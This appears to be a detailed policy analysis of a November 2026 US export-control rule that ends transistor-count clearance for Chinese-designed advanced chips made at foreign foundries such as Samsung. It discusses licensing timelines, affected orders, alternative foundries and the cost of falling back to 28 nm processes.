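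The groups overlap. D:1 contains countries that raise national-security concerns for Washington, such as China, Russia and Vietnam, and D:4 contains those that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS added the five other countries because it saw a higher risk there that chips would be diverted. According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese-funded companies that existed only in name in South-east Asia from ordering advanced chips by keeping their designs under the transistor limit. That would explain why BIS stopped relying on transistor counts for these designers, since even an accurate count doesn't show who is behind the order.

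A Malaysian start-up with no Chinese owner can also no longer use a transistor count to show that its chip doesn't need a licence. But it can apply to become an approved designer under the January 2025 criteria, and if it passes the vetting, its own datasheets will be enough. A Chinese company cannot apply, so the amendment means a licence application for every advanced chip it designs.

In January 2025, BIS stopped foundries from relying on their customers' specifications unless the designer was approved or authorised. From then on, a small Chinese designer needed a transistor count to back up its own description of a chip. The change on 19 November 2026 removed the count, which had been the only way for a Chinese phone, television or car chip to avoid a licence. Tom's Hardware's introduction to Morales's article mistakenly presents the end of reliance on customer specifications as new.

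Chinese designers cannot use a licence exception to avoid the requirement. BIS kept one for advanced chips that companies need for development and production, Morrison Foerster noted, but the January 2025 text excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. Some shipments already in transit on 19 November have 30 days to arrive if they meet certain conditions. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could amend the rule afterwards, but the rule applies in the meantime.

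### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement for advanced chips has depended on where the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the licence by having its chips delivered to an office in Singapore or Tokyo.

For a year, many exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traced the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed that requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement had lapsed too. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described this as an opening created by the Commerce Department itself,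 and noted that nobody knew how many chips had been exported through it.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters requirement had never lapsed and that its promise not to enforce applied only to the new parts of the rule. The immediate concern was finished processors, such as Nvidia's, going to Chinese companies' operations outside China. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

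In November BIS applied much the same reasoning to the company designing a chip as that guidance had applied to the company receiving it. A foundry now has to identify the ultimate parent of both companies, and the two parents may be different. For example, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Japan might design a 7 nm chip and ask Samsung to deliver it in Osaka. Because the parent is headquartered in China, Samsung can't use a transistor count to take the chip out of 3A090.a, and the delivery needs a licence.

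A European designer with a 15% Chinese investor does not become Chinese under this test, because a minority shareholder is not a parent, even if a cautious foundry like TSMC asks about the investor. The designer is harder to identify when a Chinese company sets the specification and a specialist firm in another country turns it into a layout. The January 2025 rule defined "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT" but not "designer". Failing to ask who commissioned the chip is no defence, so a foundry that simply accepted the specialist's name would be taking a considerable risk.

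### Four orders before and after 19 November

The table assumes that a foundry in Korea or Taiwan is exporting the chips and that no company on the Entity List is involved.

| Order | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi phone processor, 3 nm, 19 billion transistors | No licence, given a confirmed count | Licence |
| Baidu AI processor with HBM, 14 nm | Licence very likely, because of its performance | Licence |
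| MediaTek phone processor, 3 nm | No licence, given MediaTek's datasheet | No change |
| Chinese appliance controller, 28 nm | No licence | No change |

Xiaomi's position changed most. When it launched its XRING O1 in May 2025, it said the chip had 19 billion transistors on 109 mm² and was made on a 3 nm process. Even at an assumed 220 million transistors per square millimetre, the quick estimate is only 24 billion, so TSMC or an approved packager could easily have cleared the chip. It is also not a plausible data-centre processor, since Xiaomi rates its AI unit at 44 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits contributes a TPP of 352. These figures no longer help, because Xiaomi is Chinese and no transistor count, whoever makes it, can overcome the presumption.

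The Japanese phone site すまほん!! identified a newer Xiaomi processor, the XRING O3, as the one at risk (*中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機*, 2026). The O3 would need 58% more transistors than the O1 to reach 30 billion. If it has that many, it already needed a licence before 19 November. That count is plausible for a top phone chip, since MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 of 2024 has about 29 billion.

Some Chinese car chips exceeded the transistor limit long before the November rule. Nio says its 5 nm NX9031 driving processor has more than 50 billion transistors. A transistor count could not have cleared a chip that large, and Nio cannot be an approved or authorised designer, so under the rule's terms its foundry has needed a licence since January 2025. The November rule changed nothing for a chip like this, so it would not explain any interruption in supply.

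The first Kunlun processor can again serve as the example for the Baidu order. As a 14 nm chip, it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so Samsung could have overcome the presumption with a transistor count. But Baidu sells it for data centres and its published speed gives a TPP of 2,080, so it needed a licence anyway unless its die was larger than 650 mm². A slower Baidu chip, with a TPP below 1,600, could have gone to China without a licence until 19 November. The HBM would not have changed this, because BIS does not separately control memory already packaged with a processor. A newer, faster Baidu chip that reached 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits would have a TPP of exactly 4,800 and fall under 3A090.a whatever its die size.

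For the MediaTek order, the foundry still needs only the company's datasheet showing that the chip is outside 3A090.a. MediaTek's next processor could have 35 billion transistors and still not need a licence. Xiaomi can therefore buy a MediaTek chip more powerful than its own without a licence.

The presumption does not cover the 28 nm controller, because 28 nm processes use flat transistors. Performance density does not apply either, since only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. The foundry only has to be sure that the controller's TPP is below 4,800, and an appliance controller's TPP is far below that. The order would be treated differently if the controller were for Huawei, because separate rules apply to blacklisted companies.

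## Applying for a licence and how long the halt could last

If Samsung applied for licences on 19 November and BIS takes as long as it did on average in 2025, it will decide around 20 January 2027, though the wait could easily be longer. Phone processors probably have a good chance of a licence and AI processors a poor one, but the evidence for both judgements is thin. By early December, no one seems to have reported BIS granting or refusing a licence for any chip that the new rule held up.

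BIS may already have made decisions without announcing them. US law keeps licence applications confidential, so news of a decision usually comes from the companies, leaks or Congress.

### Who applies, and with what evidence

US rules let either the seller or the buyer apply for a licence when goods move between two foreign countries. Press accounts conflict on who has to apply, but each describes an arrangement the rules allow. In practice, either applicant needs information from the other, because Samsung knows the process, the die area and the transistor count, but only the designer knows who will buy the chip and what they will use it for.

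The applicant files electronically, naming every party to the deal and giving the chip's control-list entry, quantity, value and end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that this takes 29.7 minutes, a figure it repeated in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice about a separate rule. Gathering the evidence takes far longer. For a Xiaomi phone processor, a sensible applicant would attach the datasheet, the TPP calculation, the transistor count and proof that the chips are going into phones. The transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption, but it can still help persuade officials. BIS can return an incomplete application without a decision, and the applicant then has to start again.

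A licence normally lasts four years and covers a stated quantity, so one application can cover a chip's whole production run. If another company packages the chips, the paperwork also has to cover that company's shipment to China.

Some Chinese designers may not want to apply, because an application gives US officials details of a company's product plans, volumes and customers. This is the oversight BIS said it wanted from the rule.

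### How the agencies decide

BIS has nine days to send an application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, and an agency that loses there can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time the government spends waiting for answers from the applicant. Before refusing a licence, BIS tells the applicant that it intends to do so and allows 20 days for a response.

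The Treasury has no regular role in this process, but the Bureau of Industry and Security credited it and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, with drafting the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Licensing officers will presumably be reluctant to approve much that those two would dislike.

Much depends on the standard officials apply. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they weigh the facts without presuming approval or refusal. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised case-by-case review for licences to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A foundry can't assume that the promise covers its own shipments.

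BIS has long reviewed licence applications for data-centre chips going to China under a presumption of denial. In January 2026 it relaxed this for finished products such as Nvidia's H200, on conditions that suit American chips. For example, the product must be on sale in the United States, and an independent laboratory there must test it. An AI processor that Baidu designs for itself and has made in Korea would struggle to meet either condition, so it probably still faces a presumption of denial.

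### AI chips, phone chips and car chips

On paper, a phone processor may start in the same position as a data-centre chip, since the foundry has to treat it as one. No US official seems to have publicly promised easier treatment for phone or car chips. The expectation that phone licences will be granted is based on remarks from an industry source, which the Financial Times quoted and 박 relayed.

That source has a reasonable case. Xiaomi's XRING O1 has a small fraction of the computing power of a data-centre chip, and Xiaomi can buy a comparable processor from MediaTek without a licence. Refusing a licence would take business from TSMC and deny China very little. An official could reply that designing phone chips trains engineers for harder work. Huawei's chip unit was known for its phone processors before it designed the Ascend AI chips.

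Car chips vary more than phone chips. A controller for windows or brakes is no more threatening than a phone processor, but the chips that drive cars are AI processors. One that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800 and belongs in 3A090.a, even though it was not designed for a data centre. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng rates its Turing driving chip at about 750 trillion operations a second, which would give it a TPP of 6,000 if those are 8-bit operations. The reasons for optimism about phone-chip licences do not apply to driving chips this powerful.

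Licences for AI processors look least likely. BIS has allowed some Chinese companies, including Baidu, to buy certain American AI chips, but that is different from allowing Samsung to make Chinese-designed ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chips, and that he thought it was "probably many years behind" (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the administration is reassured by that gap, it has little reason to let Samsung make chips that would help China narrow it.

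### How long BIS takes

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023, according to China Daily's *License delays taking toll on US companies* (2026). The article's figures come from the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that trade with China. The average covers all products and destinations, including routine cases, so applications to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies are likely to take longer.

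The results of the council's own survey in July 2026 were bleaker. About two-thirds of the companies had applications that had been pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. More than half said comparable licences had taken one to three months under earlier administrations. The survey covered only 31 companies, so the 31% is nine or ten of them, and companies with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. The council also lobbies for faster licensing. However, BIS's own average also indicates long waits.

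Several companies told the council that they could not reach licensing officers by phone and did not understand how far the foreign direct product rule extends. The Commerce Department has been concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Samsung may therefore find it hard to learn informally what BIS will accept.

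The November rule will also add to the queue of licence applications. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. Many exports of advanced chips to the five countries that BIS added because of diversion risks now also need licences. These applications will arrive at about the same time as those from Samsung and TSMC.

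### Why a licence could come too late

Suppose BIS approves a phone processor on 20 January. If the foundry has kept finished chips in storage, it can ship them that week. If it has started no new wafers since 19 November and needs three months to make a batch, the first chips will leave around 20 April, five months after the halt began.

A five-month wait could force a company to cancel a phone even if it gets its licence. Phone makers book screens, cameras and assembly lines for a launch date, and rivals will have newer models out before long. Switching to a MediaTek or Qualcomm processor also takes time, because the company has to redesign the circuit board and rework the software.

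Customers for most other goods awaiting licences can switch suppliers more easily. In the council's survey, 82% of companies said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the delayed order (Imran Khalid, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, 2026), but no such supplier is available for a 3 nm phone processor.

### Could a Chinese company become an approved designer?

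Approved status would free Xiaomi's phone chips from the licence requirement, but Xiaomi cannot get it because companies with a Chinese parent are barred. It could qualify only if BIS lifted that bar or if control of the company moved abroad. Selling the chip unit to a foreign owner might work in theory, but a sale that left Xiaomi in control would probably not pass the vetting.

A start-up in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent can apply for authorised status, but it needs licences until the committee of US agencies approves it.

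Companies with authorised status could lose it before their application for approved status is decided, if the 180-day limit runs from the date they applied. The law firm ArentFox Schiff also read the original rule that way.

### Dates to watch

| Date | What happens | Effect on a chip awaiting a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami | A chance for a political agreement |
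| 21 December 2026 | Relief for goods in transit ends | None if the chip is still at the foundry |
| 10 January 2027 | The US–China trade truce ends, as does the US suspension of a rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates | Could make a licence harder to get |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comment on the November rule closes | None at once |
| 20 January 2027 | 62 days since the rule took effect | Decision due, at the 2025 average |
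| 17 February 2027 | 90 days since the rule took effect | Decision due, at the official limit |

The transit relief lasts 30 days, until Saturday 19 December, which probably explains why Faisal gives the following Monday as the last day. Such relief normally covers goods that were already on a ship or plane, or waiting at the port under a firm order, when a rule took effect. Chips usually travel by air and arrive within days, so nearly all qualifying shipments should have been delivered by now. Wafers on their way from Korea to a packaging company in Taiwan could complete that journey, but sending the finished chips on to China would be a new export.

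Anyone can comment on the rule, including a foreign foundry or its Chinese customers. A company that wants to keep its orders private can file a confidential version alongside a public one. BIS has no deadline for responding and can be slow. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) noted that BIS took comments on the January 2025 rule until 14 March 2025. When BIS narrowed the routes around the presumption 20 months later, it issued another interim rule. Comments may eventually win an exemption for phone chips, but they won't lead to the release of any chips in storage this winter.

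### What governments could change

BIS could end much of the disruption quickly if the administration wanted it to. It could exempt phone chips or issue a temporary general licence covering a whole class of shipments, as it did in 2019 for companies that were already dealing with Huawei. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not hint at either option when asked about the curbs after returning from the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. He defended the curbs and played down earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

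Pressure from Congress also makes leniency less likely. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, resigned in November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. China hardliners have since taken the lead in Congress on chip controls, according to 이 of the Korean daily Financial News. On the day the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published six months of Commerce Department approvals, covering 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). An official who approves a Kunlun processor must now expect that Congress may publish that decision too.

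On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both ministries' reported remarks dealt mainly with remote access and exports to third countries, and did not single out the change for foundries. Samsung's customers may therefore not be Beijing's first concern in any bargaining.

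Washington went ahead with the rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China does not seem to have taken any countermeasure by early December, but it could retaliate simply by letting parts of the trade truce lapse. It has extended its export waivers for certain critical minerals and its suspension of measures against 27 listings of US companies until 10 January, according to *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

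The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends on the same day. That rule would extend blacklist restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention China or the talks when it extended the suspension, but the matching dates suggest that both sides' measures are part of one deal. Nothing published links the suspension to foundry licences, but if the suspension ended, a Chinese designer half-owned by a blacklisted company would face the blacklist's restrictions as well as the presumption.

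South Korea and Taiwan cannot waive a US licence, but they can press for quicker decisions. Seoul has negotiated with Washington on Samsung's behalf before, over the supply of equipment to the company's factories in China. It also has smaller companies to consider, since the Korean firms on the list of approved packagers include Nepes, LB Semicon and Doosan Tesna, according to ETNews. If either government has objected to the rule, it seems to have done so privately. Both have reason to be cautious, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under US export controls.

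## Moving to another foreign foundry or an older process

The licence requirement still applies if a Chinese designer moves an advanced chip from Samsung to another foundry outside China, because all of these foundries depend on US technology. Without a licence, the designer has to use an older process, usually 28 nm or 40 nm. That is good enough for an appliance controller or a Wi-Fi chip, but a current phone processor would not fit on a single 28 nm chip, and an AI processor would lose most of its speed.

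### Samsung's work for Chinese designers

Several of the largest Chinese projects linked to Samsung were still at the talking stage when news of them came out.

| Date | Customer and chip | Process | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Baidu, Kunlun 1 AI processor | 14 nm | In production |
| 2024 | Baidu's Kunlun unit, logic dies | Not reported | Sold, more than three years' supply |
| Early 2025 | Baidu, AI processor | 2 nm | Talks stalled |
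| February 2026 | ByteDance, AI processor | Not reported | In talks, though ByteDance disputed the report |
| June 2026 | Nio, driving chip | 5 nm | In production |
| June 2026 | BYD and other carmakers, driving chips | 4 nm and 2 nm | In talks |

Samsung made the processor for Baidu's Kunlun 1 and mounted it beside two stacks of HBM with a combined bandwidth of 512 gigabytes a second, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology*. Baidu then used TSMC's 7 nm process for Kunlun 2, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Technology Blockade Below 7nm*, so it was already treating the two foundries as alternatives.

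The 2024 purchase of logic dies, the processor parts of AI chips before packaging, looks like stockpiling. If Samsung delivered the full quantity described by people familiar with the deal, the dies could last into 2027, and the halt would affect Baidu's existing chips less than its new ones. But the dies need packaging, probably with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States restricted sales of separate HBM stacks to China in December 2024.

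In November 2024, Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese AI designers at 7 nm and below. DIGITIMES's *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* reported that orders were likely to move to Samsung and SMIC, but noted that US limits also applied to Samsung. Within days, Samsung had reportedly told its own Chinese customers of a similar halt (TechNode's *Samsung joins TSMC to halt supply of sub 7nm chips to China* (2024)). Samsung needed the work, since its foundry business had reportedly shut half its capacity for lack of orders (SamMobile's *Latest US orders on China bring more pain for Samsung Foundry* (2024)).

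Samsung had planned to make 2 nm AI processors for Baidu in 2025 and combine them with its own HBM, but the talks stalled after President Trump took office, according to TrendForce's *Samsung-Baidu 2nm Chip Deal Reportedly Stalls Amid U.S.-China Tensions* (2025). TrendForce attributed this to possible chip tariffs and threats to American subsidies. The January 2025 rule seems a simpler explanation, because a 2 nm data-centre processor would almost certainly have been powerful enough to need a licence.

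Wang and Fan, citing Korean industry sources, report in *Samsung foundry hit by China pullbacks in 2025, eyes late-year stabilization* that other Chinese customers also dropped Samsung projects in 2025, and that uncertainty was greatest just before mass production. That November, Baidu presented a five-year plan for its Kunlun chips without naming a manufacturer. Chen and Wang, in *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions*, took the omission as a sign of doubt about the partnership. According to TrendForce, the plan scheduled the M100, which runs trained AI models, for 2026 and the M300, which can also train them, for 2027.

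Chinese interest in Samsung revived in 2026. In February, sources told Reuters that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung to manufacture a chip for running AI models (Aaj TV, *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*, 2026). ByteDance reportedly expected samples by the end of March, planned to make at least 100,000 chips that year and hoped to reach 350,000. A ByteDance spokesperson called the information inaccurate but did not say which part.

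The talks also covered memory, which was extremely scarce, and one source said its inclusion made the deal particularly attractive. Samsung could package its own HBM with the processor. Since BIS does not separately control memory packaged with a processor, a designer whose chip stayed within the other limits could get HBM this way.

Carmakers, by contrast, approached Samsung because they needed 4 nm or 2 nm chips for automated driving, which Chinese foundries could not readily supply, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks With Chinese Carmakers Like BYD* (2026). Samsung had also improved its 4 nm process, with more than 80% of chips reportedly working by May (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's 4nm chip manufacturing process reaches an important milestone*). Notebookcheck, citing the Korean newspaper Chosun, reported that Chinese makers of cryptocurrency-mining chips were also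 4 nm customers.

### Did Samsung's halt close a separate route?

Samsung was the obvious backup supplier for Chinese designers who relied on TSMC. In November 2024, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only foundries able to offer processes below 7 nm, according to TrendForce, and Intel had few outside customers. Samsung's halt can therefore be seen as the loss of a second route, on top of the loss of TSMC.

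Moving to another foreign foundry would leave Chinese designers under the same rule. The November 2026 rule applies to any foundry that uses US technology to make advanced chips, as 박 noted. It applies whichever country the foundry or packaging company ships to, according to 이 (2026) in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*, an article in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo. On 19 November, Samsung would have lost its ability to clear Chinese designs with a transistor count even if it had told its customers nothing. If it resumed shipments without licences, it would be breaking the rule.

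Investors in China seem to have treated Samsung as a separate threat. On the evening of 18 November a rumour spread that Samsung had begun its own deep checks on Chinese designers. Shanghai Securities News (2026) asked foundries and chip designers about it the next day and reported that Samsung had issued no such policy and that the rumour had grown out of the US rule. Shares in Chinese designers of AI processors fell anyway. *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* (魏, 2026) reports that by 25 November three of the four best-known had hit record lows, and that one of them, Biren, had lost nearly 25% in a day.

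Chinese companies are barred from the approved list whichever foundry they use, so they cannot take the route the same article suggests, which is to get onto the list and then place an order.

Before 19 November, though, Samsung may have been more willing than TSMC to take orders from small Chinese designers. A transistor count could clear a modest chip at either foundry, but a foundry can refuse an order that the law allows. TSMC had been through the Sophgo affair and had plenty of other customers, while Samsung had spare capacity. BIS may also have sent the two companies different letters, but such letters are not public. Any advantage Samsung offered ended when a transistor count could no longer clear a chip.

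Samsung could still be useful to a designer that gets a licence, because TSMC's capacity is in heavy demand. A licensed chip needs a foundry with room to make it and, if it is for AI, a supply of HBM. But the designer should choose a foundry before applying, because the licence names the parties to the deal, and a licence for chips made by Samsung cannot just be taken to TSMC.

### Intel, GlobalFoundries, UMC and Rapidus

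Four other foundries outside China are possible alternatives. GlobalFoundries and Intel are American, UMC is Taiwanese, and Rapidus is a new Japanese company with government backing.

| Foundry | Newest process | Older process outside the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 18A, in the 2 nm generation | None widely offered |
| GlobalFoundries | 12 nm | 22 nm, 28 nm and 40 nm |
| UMC | 14 nm | 22 nm, 28 nm and 40 nm |
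| Rapidus | 2 nm, with volume production planned for 2027 | None |

Intel is the only one of the four already making chips as advanced as Samsung's best, but it is unlikely to help Chinese designers avoid US rules. Chips shipped from an American factory are subject to those rules automatically, even without a foreign direct product rule. Intel's older foundry process, Intel 16, uses non-planar transistors, so it also falls under the presumption.

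Rapidus has little to offer until it reaches volume production. It developed its 2 nm process with IBM and uses American equipment, so its location in Japan will not help a Chinese customer.

GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7 nm process in 2018, and UMC decided against one at about the same time. Their 12 nm and 14 nm processes were still a real option for Chinese designers until November. At that density, even the largest possible chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so a foundry that did its own packaging could have cleared a television or network chip by counting its transistors. UMC and Intel are preparing a 12 nm process in Arizona, but it too will come under the presumption.

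The older processes at GlobalFoundries and UMC are still available to Chinese designers. Both companies offer 22 nm processes with flat transistors, which use somewhat less power and space than 28 nm ones. Samsung also has an 18 nm process with flat transistors, but it is close to the 16/14 nm boundary, so a designer should ask for a written classification before relying on it. UMC also makes 28 nm chips at its plant in Xiamen, so a Chinese customer can stay with a Taiwanese foundry and take delivery in China.

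All of these foundries have to watch for blacklisted customers, whichever manufacturing process they use. In November 2024 BIS fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending wafers worth about $17 million to a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself.

### What Samsung and Korean packaging companies could lose

Nobody has published the value of the orders Samsung is holding back, but the ByteDance project gives an idea of the scale. If each processor covers 330 mm², about 177 fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work, each wafer yields 124 usable processors, so 350,000 chips would take roughly 2,800 wafers. At an assumed price of $15,000 a wafer, Samsung would earn about $42 million, or 1.3% of one quarter's foundry revenue.

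If each chip carried two HBM stacks at an assumed $300 apiece, ByteDance would pay $210 million for memory, five times what it would pay for the processors. But in a shortage, Samsung can sell that HBM to someone else. It could also give unused wafer capacity to another customer, particularly at 4 nm.

Finished chips are a bigger problem because Samsung made them to one customer's design and nobody else can use them. In July 2025 Samsung projected a 56% fall in quarterly operating profit and attributed its chip division's weakness partly to US restrictions and inventory write-downs, according to Fortune's *Samsung projects a 56% plunge in operating profit* (2025). In its results later that month, Samsung linked some of those write-downs to AI chips that its foundry business could not sell to China. It could face similar losses if BIS refuses licences for finished chips, unless its contracts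 make the customers pay.

Samsung's foundry could lose every Chinese order for advanced chips while most of the company's sales in China continued. Samsung's exports to China rose 54% between 2023 and 2024, but that figure can make the halt look far more damaging than it is, because it covers everything Samsung sells there, including memory. When Shaik (2025) describes Samsung's growing dependence on Chinese customers in *Samsung's AI chip business now depends on Chinese firms more than ever*, he is also writing about memory, specifically HBM.

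The greater loss for Samsung's foundry may be future customers. BYD would have been a larger customer than Nio, and a carmaker that adopts a chip usually buys it for years. Samsung has been trying to show that companies other than Tesla will trust its newest processes to make driving chips. It now has to tell Chinese carmakers that each design depends on an American licence.

The other Korean companies on the list of approved packagers are Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco, according to 이 in ETNews. Small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the route these companies offered. The packagers can no longer clear advanced chips for designers from China or the other affected countries, but can still do so for a Korean or European start-up.

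No one has published figures for their losses. LB Semicon and Steco do much of their work on display drivers, which mostly use older processes, so they have probably lost less than packagers that had hoped to win Chinese AI designs.

### How much fits on a 28 nm chip

TSMC's guidance leaves most Chinese designers with the 28 nm and 40 nm processes, provided they do without HBM and advanced packaging. Real chips are a better guide to the transistor density of these processes than a foundry's theoretical maximum. AMD's 28 nm Fiji graphics processor, from 2015, has 8.9 billion transistors on 596 mm², or nearly 15 million per square millimetre, compared with about 65 million for Nvidia's 7 nm A100.

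Multiplying these densities by 858 mm², the largest area standard equipment can print, gives the most transistors a designer could realistically expect on one chip.

| Process | Example | Transistors per mm² | Largest possible chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | AMD Cayman, 2010 | 6.8 million | 5.8 billion |
| 28 nm | AMD Fiji, 2015 | 14.9 million | 12.8 billion |
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100, 2020 | 65 million | 56 billion |

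A designer who goes back from 7 nm to 28 nm therefore gets less than a quarter of the transistors, even on the largest chip. Few would want to make one that big, because a wafer holds only about 60 of them and a single defect can ruin a whole chip.

At Fiji's transistor density, Xiaomi's XRING O1, which has 19 billion transistors, would cover about 1,275 mm², or 1.5 times the area of the largest chip the equipment can print. Nio's driving processor, which has more than 50 billion, would have to be split across at least four chips of that maximum size. Advanced packaging could connect them closely, but TSMC's conditions rule that out.

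### The cost in power and memory speed

An older process also uses far more electricity for the same work. TSMC has said that an improved version of its 16 nm process uses 70% less power than 28 nm at the same speed, that 10 nm uses 35% less than 16 nm, and that 7 nm uses 40% less than 10 nm. By those figures, a circuit that needs 12 watts at 7 nm would need about 100 watts at 28 nm (0.30 × 0.65 × 0.60 ≈ 0.12).

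Foundries choose comparisons that favor their new processes, so the gap between real products is often smaller than they claim. Google's first AI processor, made at 28 nm, could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second within a 75-watt limit. Qualcomm's 7 nm Cloud AI 100 card reaches about 400 trillion at the same power. Neither uses HBM. The newer chip is a little over four times as fast, although better design accounts for some of the difference.

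Google's chip also shows why memory speed matters. Its ordinary memory supplied only 34 gigabytes a second, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for data. Google's 2017 paper *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* estimated that the faster memory used on graphics cards would have tripled the chip's useful speed.

Graphics memory doesn't need advanced packaging, so a Chinese designer could still use it. Nvidia's 2015 Titan X graphics card, which has a 28 nm processor, has 12 gigabytes of this memory and can read it at 336 gigabytes a second. A 70-gigabyte language model would need six of these cards, which together could read the whole model at most 29 times a second while drawing up to 1,500 watts. One H20, which uses HBM, can read it about 57 times a second on 400 watts.

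On these figures, the older cards use more than seven times as much energy to read the model once, before counting delays from passing data between cards. A new 28 nm card with today's graphics memory would do better, but a data centre with limited power would still get much less work out of it.

HBM can work with a 28 nm processor. AMD's 28 nm Fiji used four stacks of early HBM to reach 512 gigabytes a second, the same as Kunlun 1. TSMC's refusal to combine the two therefore rules out the best use of 28 nm for AI. A designer could ask whether Samsung or UMC would allow the combination, provided the finished chip's TPP stays below the control-list limits.

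### Products that can use older processes

Many products do not need an advanced process. Controllers for appliances, Bluetooth and basic Wi-Fi chips, display drivers and the chips that control a car's windows and brakes are commonly made on 28 nm, 40 nm or older processes. Their designers have little reason to move to a newer one even when they can, because older wafers are cheaper. They also have suppliers in China, where Nexchip recently developed a 28 nm process, according to The Next Web (2026).

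Chips made on a 28 nm process can also run simple driver assistance. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese designer, launched its 28 nm Journey 2 in 2019 to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. It performs about 4 trillion operations a second on 2 watts. Xpeng's Turing chip is rated at nearly 190 times that speed, so a carmaker that switched to 28 nm could keep its lane warnings but would have to give up automated city driving.

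Older processes are a poor fit for phone processors. Apple's A7, which Samsung made at 28 nm for the 2013 iPhone 5s, has about a billion transistors on roughly the same area as the XRING O1. A Chinese phone maker would do much better to buy a modern processor from MediaTek than to use its own chip made on a process that old.

Mining chips may be the worst case, because miners compete almost entirely on electricity costs. Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining machines, sold a 28 nm model in 2014 that used about 510 joules per trillion calculations. Its 2023 model, the S21, has 5 nm chips and uses 17.5 joules, about a thirtieth as much. A new 28 nm machine would benefit from about twelve years of better circuit design, but it would still lose money wherever the S21 only just breaks even. Mining chips are small and use no HBM, so they could easily have passed a transistor-count test before 19 November.

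Older processes are adequate for some AI processors but not others. A 28 nm chip in a security camera can recognise faces, and one in a loudspeaker can recognise spoken commands, because these tasks need only small models that fit in modest memory. Running a large chatbot on such chips is possible but expensive, and training one would take an impractical number of them.

### How long a redesign takes and what it costs

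A designer moving a chip from Samsung to UMC can usually keep the description of what the circuits do, but engineers have to lay out the transistors and wiring again under UMC's rules. They also need new versions of memory blocks and of the circuits that connect the chip to other parts, often licensed from specialist firms. After checking the layout, they pay for new masks, wait for wafers and test the first chips. A serious mistake means repeating the last few steps.

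International Business Strategies, an American consultancy, estimated in 2018 that designing a new chip cost about $51 million at 28 nm and $298 million at 7 nm, including software. The estimates are for a large, complicated product, and many engineers think they are too high. A company adapting an existing design would pay less, particularly if it already had the software. Moving a 7 nm chip to another 7 nm foundry could still cost tens of millions of dollars, and the designer would then need a US licence.

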